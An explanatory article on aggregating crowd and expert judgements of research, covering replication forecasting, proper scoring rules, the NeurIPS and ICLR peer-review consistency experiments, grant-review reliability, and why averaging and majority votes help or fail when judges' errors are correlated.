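# Aggregating crowd and expert judgement to evaluate research

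## What is being judged, and how is a judgement scored?

Aggregating judgement means combining several people's judgements of the same thing into one by a stated rule. In research evaluation, that thing is usually a published claim, a manuscript or a proposal. The rule can be as simple as averaging scores or as elaborate as running a betting market. Editors, funders and readers want these combined judgements because they have to act early. A funder pays for a project before the research is done, and a journal accepts a paper long before later work confirms or overturns it.

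There are several alternatives to the plain average. In a Delphi group, people give private estimates, see anonymous feedback and revise. In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to the same questions and are scored once the answers are known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer. All of these methods depend on elicitation, the procedure for getting a person's judgement, which includes the wording of the question, the format of the answer and the payment.

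### Three meanings of research quality

"Good research" can mean that a finding is true, that the researchers did the work well, or that the work was worth doing. A study can easily have one of these qualities without the others. Chance can give a careful trial a false result or a sloppy one a true result, and a flawless study can answer a question that nobody needed answered.

In *Co-existing Notions of Research Quality* (2019), Langfeldt, Nedeva and colleagues identified three recurring attributes of research quality: originality, plausibility or reliability, and value or usefulness. They trace the list to Michael Polanyi's 1962 work, in which plausibility meant rejecting fraud and conclusions that look unsound given current knowledge. Plausibility or reliability covers both whether the findings are true and how well the work was done, while originality and value mainly concern whether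 the work was worth doing. What counts as plausible or reliable also varies by field. Experimental scientists look for results that others can repeat, engineers sometimes treat successful industrial use as the sign of reliability, and economists want well-specified, testable models. Two competent reviewers can therefore grade a paper differently even when they agree on all the facts about it.

The journal eLife, which no longer makes accept-or-reject decisions after peer review, asks its reviewers to rate the significance of a paper's findings separately from the strength of its evidence. They choose one of five words for significance, from "useful" to "landmark", and one of six for strength, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". One of the journal's invented examples describes a "fundamental" discovery about how cells move that rests partly on "inadequate" analyses. In the study reported in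 *Finding the right words to evaluate research* (2024), participants tended to interpret eLife's terms less consistently than a plainer set. Even with the plainer terms, only about two thirds of participants ranked the words in the intended order.

In its glossary, *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes open research practices, describes a credible finding as one worth taking seriously given its methods, and warns that "credible" does not mean "true". The glossary also distinguishes three ways of repeating a study. Reproduction runs the same analysis on the same data, a robustness check runs a different but defensible analysis on the same data, and replication tests the same question with new data. SCORE, a large programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, applied all three to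 social and behavioural science. The results were only weakly related to one another, according to the Center's summary, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), so a paper whose results can be reproduced may still fail to replicate.

### Four kinds of check

Ground truth is the later fact or result used to check a judgement. Research questions fall into four grades by what is available for this check: an outcome that arrives soon, one that arrives late, a more careful judgement by someone trusted, or no ground truth.

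Replication is the best example of an outcome that arrives soon. A replication usually counts as successful if the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original, but the threshold for significance varies. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts from four replication projects. Three required a p-value (the chance of data at least this extreme if there were no effect) below 0.05. The fourth, Many Labs 2, which ran its replications at many laboratories with large samples, required a p-value below 0.0001.

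Anyone who asks people to forecast a replication has to specify the sample, the threshold and the measure of success beforehand. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, recommend a test from decision analysis, in which a question is complete if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking for more information. "Will this finding replicate?" fails the test because it leaves out those details.

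The replication rate depends heavily on how success is defined. SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers succeeded by the usual rule, but the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen published criteria. The highest rate came from combining the original and new data, which makes the original positive result part of the test. In *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), Daniel Lakens objects to offering so many criteria. He argues that a replication should test whether researchers can make the original claim again by the original standard. On that view, only significance and effect size are relevant, and the other eleven criteria measure something else. Because the choice of criterion changes both what is measured and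 the result, there is good reason to fix one criterion before collecting forecasts, whichever it is.

A failed replication does not prove the original finding false, because the new study may have missed a real effect and always differs from the original in some way. For example, Tyner and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment on political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. A replication's result is therefore ground truth for whether the replication succeeds, but good but not conclusive evidence of whether the original finding is true.

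A paper's influence takes time to appear and is usually measured by citation count. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, in *Citations, Citation Indicators, and Research Quality* (2019), argue that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and find no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. *Citation metrics covary with researchers' assessments of the quality of their works* (2023) reports slightly more favourable results. Researchers' ratings of their own papers rose with citations on every dimension, most of all for scientific importance, though even that correlation was not very strong. Forecasters who predict citations well have therefore shown some ability to judge what other scientists will use, but perhaps not much else.

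If there will be no outcome to score judgements against, an organiser can use a trusted evaluator's verdict instead. For example, a funder might commission a week-long review of one proposal in twenty and ask a crowd to predict what the verdict would be on each of the twenty. At best, the crowd will match the evaluator, including the evaluator's errors.

Some questions have answers that nobody can check. For example, if a disaster never happens, nobody will observe how much a piece of AI safety research (work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) lowered its probability.

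The way judgements can be checked limits the choice of method, because a tournament needs known answers to score forecasts against and a market needs an event that settles the bets. Averaging and Delphi groups are always possible, but without ground truth nobody can tell how accurate their judgements are.

| Kind of check | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome that arrives soon | A replication under way | Tournaments, prediction markets, extra weight for people with good records |
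| Outcome that arrives late | Influence after ten years | The same in principle, but payment and feedback come too late to help much |
| Judgement by a trusted evaluator | An in-depth review of a few items | Forecasts of the verdict, scored on the items reviewed |
| None | The value of a disaster averted | Averaging, Delphi groups, peer prediction |

One project can fall into several rows. SCORE's organisers wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 papers, far more than anyone could replicate. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes how one forecasting team therefore combined a decision market, in which the crowd's forecasts help to choose which claims to replicate, with a form of peer prediction that needs no replication results.

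### Crowds, experts and two sorts of expertise

A crowd in this literature need not consist of laypeople. The forecasters in Gordon and colleagues' data were mostly academics who had answered calls on blogs, mailing lists and Twitter. They counted as a crowd because the organisers took volunteers and pooled their answers, instead of picking a few people for their standing. Winkler and colleagues define an expert as someone whose special skills and training have given them superior knowledge of a field, and access to that knowledge.

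Knowing a subject and judging claims about it are separate skills. Winkler and colleagues point out that a geologist may have no experience of expressing beliefs as probabilities, and they consider training in this a crucial step of any elicitation. Skill in judging research includes weighing evidence, reading statistics and knowing how often findings of a given kind hold up. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (2022) proposes defining expertise in peer review as such a skill, which people build through deliberate practice, because status and publications are unreliable guides to expertise.

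The best-known evidence for that view comes from *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), which reports six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated how well they and each other would do on factual questions from their own area, then answered the questions. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85, but peer ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop. However, the workshops were small, with 13 to 25 people and five to ten questions each, and after discussion the more highly regarded participants were somewhat more accurate in five of the six. The data are therefore as consistent with a weak link between status and accuracy as with no link.

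In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), an exploratory analysis found no relationship between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but a moderate one between accuracy and numeracy. More accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their area. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), cancer researchers did, if anything, slightly worse on studies in their own specialty, where they were more optimistic.

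### Scoring a probability

Comparisons of this kind need a score. Yes-or-no answers can be scored by counting how many are right. Probabilities carry more information, but a bad scoring rule encourages people to game it. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau faced this problem with rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather, and he proposed a formula under which they gain nothing by such hedging.

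In its modern form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 on a study that replicates scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and on a study that fails, 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the scores in the 1950 paper are twice as large.)

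Suppose a reviewer really believes that a study has probability *p* of replicating and reports *q*. The score the reviewer should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The reviewer cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), but (*q* − *p*)² falls to zero when the report equals the belief. If the reviewer's belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. A scoring rule is proper if the honest report gets the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only the honest report does, as is the case here.

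Some plausible scoring rules reward exaggeration. One is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring. A reviewer who believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7 expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 from claiming certainty. Gordon and colleagues used this measure to compare prediction markets with surveys, and the markets scored better. Market prices were also further from 0.5 than survey forecasts, so part of the markets' advantage may come from the measure.

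### Calibration and discrimination

A single score doesn't show why a forecaster did well or badly. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives many studies a 0.8 probability of replicating, about 80% of them replicate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false.

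In a hypothetical example, three forecasters estimate the probability that each of ten studies will replicate, and five of the studies do. Ada gives every study 0.5. Ben gives 0.8 to five studies, four of which replicate, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which replicates. Chloe divides the studies into the same two groups as Ben but is far too optimistic, and gives 0.9 to the group he rated higher and 0.7 to the other.

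| Forecaster | Brier score | AUC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Ben | 0.16 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Chloe | 0.29 | 0.80 | 50% |

The AUC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen study that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counting half. The five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. Ben has 16 in the right order, 8 tied and one reversed, for a score of 20 out of 25, or 0.80. Chloe's forecasts put the studies in the same order, so her AUC is also 0.80. Classification accuracy counts every forecast of 0.5 or more as a "yes" and measures how many answers are correct. It treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike, and it ranks Chloe no higher than Ada, although Chloe knows much more.

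Ada's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since half the studies replicated as forecast, but a funder can't use them to tell which half. Brier had already recognised that agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough, and that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1. Chloe's forecasts are informative but too high, which is easier to fix, because anyone who knows Chloe's record can lower the numbers to recover Ben's forecasts.

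The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions, minus a term for discrimination (often called resolution), plus a term for calibration error. For Ben that is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0, and for Chloe it is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.13.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the results of a competition for automated forecasts of replication, which the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. In the first round, no team beat a Brier score of 0.25, and the median AUC was 0.53, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. In round two, every team's best model beat 0.25. About 78% of the claims that the models rated in the top fifth for likelihood of replication did replicate, against 33% in the bottom fifth. The gap was nearly as wide in round three, at 61% against 29%, yet only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The main reason seems to be that claims with very high forecasts replicated much less often than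 the forecasts implied. Teams had perhaps learned from the earlier rounds, in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, compared with 46% in round three. This explanation is tentative because round three had only 41 claims.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a difference between them may reflect how predictable the events were rather than how good the forecasters were. In a field where nine findings in ten replicate, a person who has read none of the papers and answers 0.9 every time scores 0.09, which is much better than Ben's score.

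## How reliable is ordinary peer review?

Most journals, conferences and funders already combine expert judgements through peer review, so it is the baseline for every alternative. Organisers can rarely check its verdicts against ground truth, so most studies measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often or how closely independent judges' verdicts on the same item match. Judges can agree and still be wrong, but if a verdict depends mainly on who reviews the paper, it carries little information about the paper itself.

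### How a few opinions become one decision

At many journals, including *Nature* and *PNAS*, reviewers do not talk to one another. An editor reads their reports, usually two or three, and decides without a formula.

Machine-learning conferences, which often rank above journals in computer science, typically assign each paper three or four reviewers, who score it and write reports. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores, and an area chair, whose role resembles a journal editor's, recommends acceptance or rejection. Area chairs do more than average the scores. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) studied ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. Among papers with high average scores, the rejected ones had more varied scores than the accepted ones, which suggests that one strongly negative review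 can outweigh several good ones.

Grant panels usually average their reviewers' scores. At the US National Institutes of Health, reviewers score each proposal from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), meet to discuss it and submit final scores. The agency averages these, ranks the proposals and funds them down to a cutoff, though its staff have some discretion. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, points out that the cutoff tends to be close to the best possible score, so a single bad review can prevent a proposal that everyone else likes from being funded. For example, if four reviewers give a proposal a 2, a fifth score of 7 raises its average from 2 to 3.

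### The NeurIPS experiments

The most direct test of reliability is to run the whole process twice on the same papers. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs. They chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two committees that independently judged all the chosen papers. Of these, 166 completed the process. Before the results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence predicted 20%. The median forecast on SciCast, a public forecasting platform, was about 30%.

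The 2021 chairs repeated the test on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs, without telling either committee that a second copy existed. The analysis covers the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reviews.

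Two committees that each accept a share *a* of papers at random would disagree on a share 2*a*(1 − *a*) of all papers. The last column of the table applies this formula to the 2021 committees' average acceptance rate of 22.7%.

| | 2014 | 2021 | Random decisions at the 2021 acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 | |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
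| Rejections that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

The committees clearly did better than chance, but a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 of the test papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a rerun would accept between 38% and a little over 60% of the same papers again. The 2021 disagreement rate is probably somewhat too low, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the other 764 papers, compared with about 39% if decisions were random.

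Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs had marked decisions that could easily have gone one step the other way, and counting those as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. When the organisers later showed chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their original decision in 45% and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. But on 24 papers both committees were unanimous and reached opposite verdicts, and in other cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed.

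The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but they had only 3 in common, barely better than chance. This is perhaps partly because chairs also considered how widely a talk would appeal. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would probably make its decisions more arbitrary.

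### What an acceptance means now

The two NeurIPS experiments remain the only direct measurements of this kind at large machine-learning conferences. More recent estimates come from models fitted to ICLR's public scores.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used final scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees for each paper. The estimated disagreement was 20–25%, with no robust trend over the period. The true figure may be higher, since the model underestimated disagreement in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, predicting 21.9% (assuming four reviewers per paper) when the observed figure was 26.6%. Allowing for randomness in the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%.

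Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from first-round scores, which reviewers give before any discussion. Between ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2027, the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458, and the estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. They then simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by average score, defining a paper's quality as what its reviewers would agree on over many independent reviews.

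| ICLR conference | Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again | Papers in the top tenth by quality that are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 56% | 13% |
| 2025 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 47% | 25% |

Random selection would return 32% of the list. The simulated conference reversed 36% fewer acceptances than chance in 2023, about the same as NeurIPS in 2021, but only 22% fewer in 2027. The comparison with NeurIPS is rough because its committees discussed the papers and the simulated ones did not.

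Through 2025, the decline seems to have happened because fewer papers received clearly high ratings and more clustered around the acceptance threshold, where ordinary differences of opinion decide the outcome. Careless reviewing does not seem to explain it, since the scores for any one paper were no more scattered than before. Most of the sharp drop in 2027 occurred because ICLR moved from six rating levels to four and papers had about three reviews each instead of nearly four.

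Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in final scores up to 2025, which agrees with Huang. Whether ICLR's decisions became more arbitrary in those years therefore depends on whether discussion adds information or merely makes reviewers' scores more similar. Only first-round scores were available for 2027, so the 47% is a warning about the process but does not measure its decisions.

Written reviews may be as good as they used to be. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, examined reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing. They measured how much a review covers, whether it asks for concrete changes and whether it ties its criticisms to specific parts of the paper. They found no consistent decline in the median review. A steady median could hide a growing number of very poor reviews, and a detailed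 review can still reach the wrong verdict. Acceptance could also have become a weaker sign of a paper's quality, since reviews can stay equally thorough while papers become harder to tell apart.

### How far scores can be compared

Reviewers differ in how generous they are, and a conference can correct for that. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each NeurIPS 2014 score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). Even after a conference corrects for leniency, about half of the remaining variance in scores comes from reviewers' particular opinions of papers.

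Papers with the same score also have different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) compared 50,289 ICLR papers by topic. Among papers with an average score near 5, the conference accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. This eightfold ratio exaggerates the problem because it compares the extremes of 55 small groups and pools six years with different acceptance thresholds. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at the same score was 6.2 percentage points, some of which must be due to chance. Topic still helped predict acceptance in a joint test that controlled for score and year.

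This means that a funder or conference shouldn't rank work from different fields by raw score. It doesn't show that any topic was treated unfairly, because if reviewers in one field score more harshly, an area chair should accept papers there at lower scores.

Grant reviews are no more reliable. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, drew on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging helps, because if one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability

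*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a single review has a reliability of *r* = 0.25, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.50. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the four funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application, far more than is practical for most funders.

Reliability can also be low because the applications are much alike. The Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, had the smallest disagreements but also the lowest reliability, because its scores varied so little from one application to the next. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes a similar problem in earlier research, where reliabilities ran from 0.00 to 0.50 but several studies had covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. Low reliability is still a problem for a funder choosing among strong proposals, since those are the proposals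 it must separate.

### What discussion does to scores

Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but it is much less clear whether it makes their judgements more accurate. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) cites four earlier studies, three of research funding and one of hospital care, in which discussion raised agreement within each group. Agreement between separate groups judging the same case did not improve and often fell. If discussion had helped each group find the right answer, agreement between groups should have risen too.

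At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed with discussion, from 0.575 before to 0.586 after. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 over the rebuttal and discussion period, but those reviewers had read the same replies and talked to one another.

The direction of score changes varies. In grant panels, reviewers make larger changes when lowering scores than when raising them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 30% of scores and lowered 1.5%, and reviewers whose scores were well below the others' were especially likely to change them. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such changes without giving the reviewers any new information. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Actual discussion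 may do better because real authors sometimes correct a reviewer's mistake, though the public scores don't show how often.

One suspected cause of false agreement is herding, in which people follow others instead of relying on their own information. Stelmakh and colleagues tested one form of it at ICML 2020, another large machine-learning conference, using 1,544 papers that looked borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For about half the papers, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the most negative one to join, and for the rest they reversed the order. This changed who spoke first while keeping the mix of participants similar.

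The requests worked, since the reviewers who opened the discussion had given average initial scores of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a six-point scale. If first speakers had undue influence, the conference should have accepted a larger share of papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, reviewers tended to move towards the average of the initial scores.

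The trial is good evidence against a large first-speaker effect in this setting, where reviewers had already written down their opinions and did not know each other's names. It does not rule out other social pressures, such as deference to a majority or, in a face-to-face panel, to a senior colleague. Earlier studies found agreement within groups, and its cause remains unknown.

### The case for peer review

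Peer review does seem to filter out weak work. Cortes and Lawrence compared NeurIPS 2014 scores with citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) partly attributes the weak correlation among accepted papers to their scores all being fairly high, which leaves little variation to correlate with citations. Reviewers also missed some influential work. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

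Agreement figures can make peer review look better at filtering out weak work than it is. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. But when most applications fail, two reviewers deciding at random will also agree on most of the failures. At NeurIPS 2021, committees reversed each other's acceptances and rejections 35% less often than chance would predict. The near-random choice of papers for special presentations is better evidence than the grant figures that reviewers struggle to judge the strongest work.

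A second defence is that review improves papers by catching errors and prompting authors to explain themselves better. The NeurIPS experiments did not test this, because they compared decisions rather than successive drafts. Reviewers in the experiments did catch serious mistakes, though. In 2021 the chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they judged to be a fatal flaw.

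Disagreement can also be legitimate, since reviewers weigh originality and rigour differently and a conference may want both views. Hesselberg and colleagues found that subject specialists' scores deviated about 15% more from one another than general panel members' scores did, although they had expected specialists to agree more. They suggest that specialists may notice more issues on which informed people differ. Cortes and Lawrence add that inconsistent errors can be less harmful than consistent ones, which shut out the same kind of paper every time. An author whose paper is rejected by bad luck can submit it elsewhere, and Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 rejected papers to other venues.

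None of this makes an individual decision more dependable. As Hesselberg and colleagues argue, a funding process is unreliable if a different set of reviewers would probably have reversed the decision, even when every reviewer had good reasons. Cortes and Lawrence propose asking reviewers for separate scores on clarity, rigour, significance and originality, and having the programme committee agree on how to combine them. Reviewers could still disagree about a paper, but they would no longer each decide privately how to weigh originality against rigour.

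## When do many judgements beat one good judge?

Peer review pools the opinions of a handful of people. The classic case for asking many more comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) analysed the 787 legible entries and reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%.

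The crowd's mean guess was even closer than its median. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found small copying errors. The corrected median was 1,208 lb, and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197 lb.

This crowd may have been unusually expert. Perry-Coste (1907), who knew such contests from Cornwall, suspected in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* that most entrants were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. If so, the contest shows what a large panel of experts can do, which is closer to the situation of a funder or a journal.

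### Why averaging reduces error

One lucky contest proves little, but there is a general reason to expect averages to do well. Suppose several reviewers score a paper whose true worth is *θ*. Call a reviewer's score *x* and the mean score *m*. Each reviewer's error splits into two parts:

*x* − *θ* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *θ*).

Now square both sides and average over the reviewers. The cross term disappears, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is

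(*m* − *θ*)² = average of (*x* − *θ*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)².

The squared error of the average judgement equals the average squared error of the judges minus the spread of their judgements. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues trace this identity to a 1994 paper on neural networks by Krogh and Vedelsby in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). It also applies to the Brier score, so the score of the averaged forecast equals the forecasters' average score minus the spread of their forecasts.

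Say three reviewers give scores of 6, 4 and 8 to a paper that is worth 5. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. Their mean is 6, and the squared distances from it are 0, 4 and 4, which average 2.67. The squared error of the mean is 3.67 − 2.67 = 1. In Galton's contest the mean was right, so the entrants' average squared error came entirely from the spread of their guesses. The standard deviation of the guesses, about 62 lb, was therefore also the typical size of an entrant's error.

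The identity guarantees that the average does at least as well as a randomly picked reviewer would be expected to do, but not that it beats the best reviewer. In the example, the reviewers who said 6 and 4 were each as close as the mean.

More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the mean more accurate, either. If the third reviewer had said 11 instead of 8, the spread would have risen from 2.67 to 8.67, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 3.67 to 12.67, so the squared error of the mean would have risen from 1 to 4. For this reason, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines a crowd's diversity as weakly correlated errors among its members, not as a wide spread of estimates.

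### The limit set by shared errors

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. If every reviewer overrates fashionable topics by two points, their average will also be two points too high, however many reviewers there are.

More often, judges share part of their error, because they read the same literature, trained in the same methods or fell for the same misleading figure. Suppose each judge's error has variance *σ*² and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of a sum of *n* errors consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

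*σ*² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but *r* stays the same. The table gives the variance of the average as a fraction of a single judge's variance.

| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 3 judges to 30 cuts the variance of their average only from 0.53 to 0.32 of a single judge's, and no crowd, however large, is more accurate than 3.3 independent judges. An organiser would then do better to recruit a few people who make different mistakes than more people of the same kind.

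The same reasoning shows when a weaker judge is worth adding to a stronger one. With equal weights and uncorrelated errors, the average of two judges beats the better one as long as the weaker judge's error variance is less than three times the better judge's. This limit falls to 1.7 times if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.2 times if the correlation is 0.8.

Correlated errors also make the reliability figures for peer review harder to interpret. The estimate that 8 to 14 reviewers are needed for a reliability of 0.75 comes from a formula that counts all agreement between reviewers as information about the application. If reviewers agree partly because they share a prejudice, averaging more reviews makes the score more repeatable, but the score is less accurate than the reliability figure suggests. Nobody can tell how much of the agreement is shared error without a ground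 truth to check the scores against.

Tests against known outcomes show the value of uncorrelated judges. Aitchison and colleagues tested five large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, on 113 yes-or-no forecasting questions. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models and averaged each set. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok 4 from the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that either could replace the other. The gaps are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

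People who consult the same AI model may also share its mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new form of social influence, in which many forecasters privately ask one authoritative source. They could lose their independence even if they never see each other's answers.

### Majority votes

A group can answer a yes-or-no question by voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and that its advantage grows with the number of voters. His proof assumes that the question has a correct answer, that the voters make their mistakes independently, and that each is right more than half the time.

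If three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

| Independent judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
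|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |

Judges can easily do worse than chance on a particular kind of question, for example when a finding is surprising but true and most of them rely on the same outdated theory. A majority vote can't correct this. The "surprisingly popular" method is designed to pick out the answer of a well-informed minority in such cases, by comparing how common each answer is with how common people expected it to be.

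Unequal ability is another problem for small groups. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, so adding the two colleagues makes the decision worse. It would take about 40 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, to match the good judge.

### Would open review by many readers be better?

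Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, use Condorcet's result to argue for replacing journal review with open review, in which authors post papers online and any reader can publish a score and comments. Their argument doesn't require people to spend more time reviewing. When a journal rejects a paper, the next journal normally ignores the earlier reviews, whereas public reviews accumulate. The same effort would therefore leave each paper with more usable reviews.

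They then argue that journal review can work only if reviewers are better than chance at recognising good work and researchers roughly agree on what good work is. They say anyone who trusts journals already accepts both conditions, which are two of Condorcet's three assumptions. If reviewers also judge independently, which is the third assumption, adding reviewers improves decisions. Similarly, when reviewers give numerical scores, the variance of the average of *n* scores falls as *σ*²/*n*, so adding reviewers makes it less likely that two papers are ranked in the wrong order.

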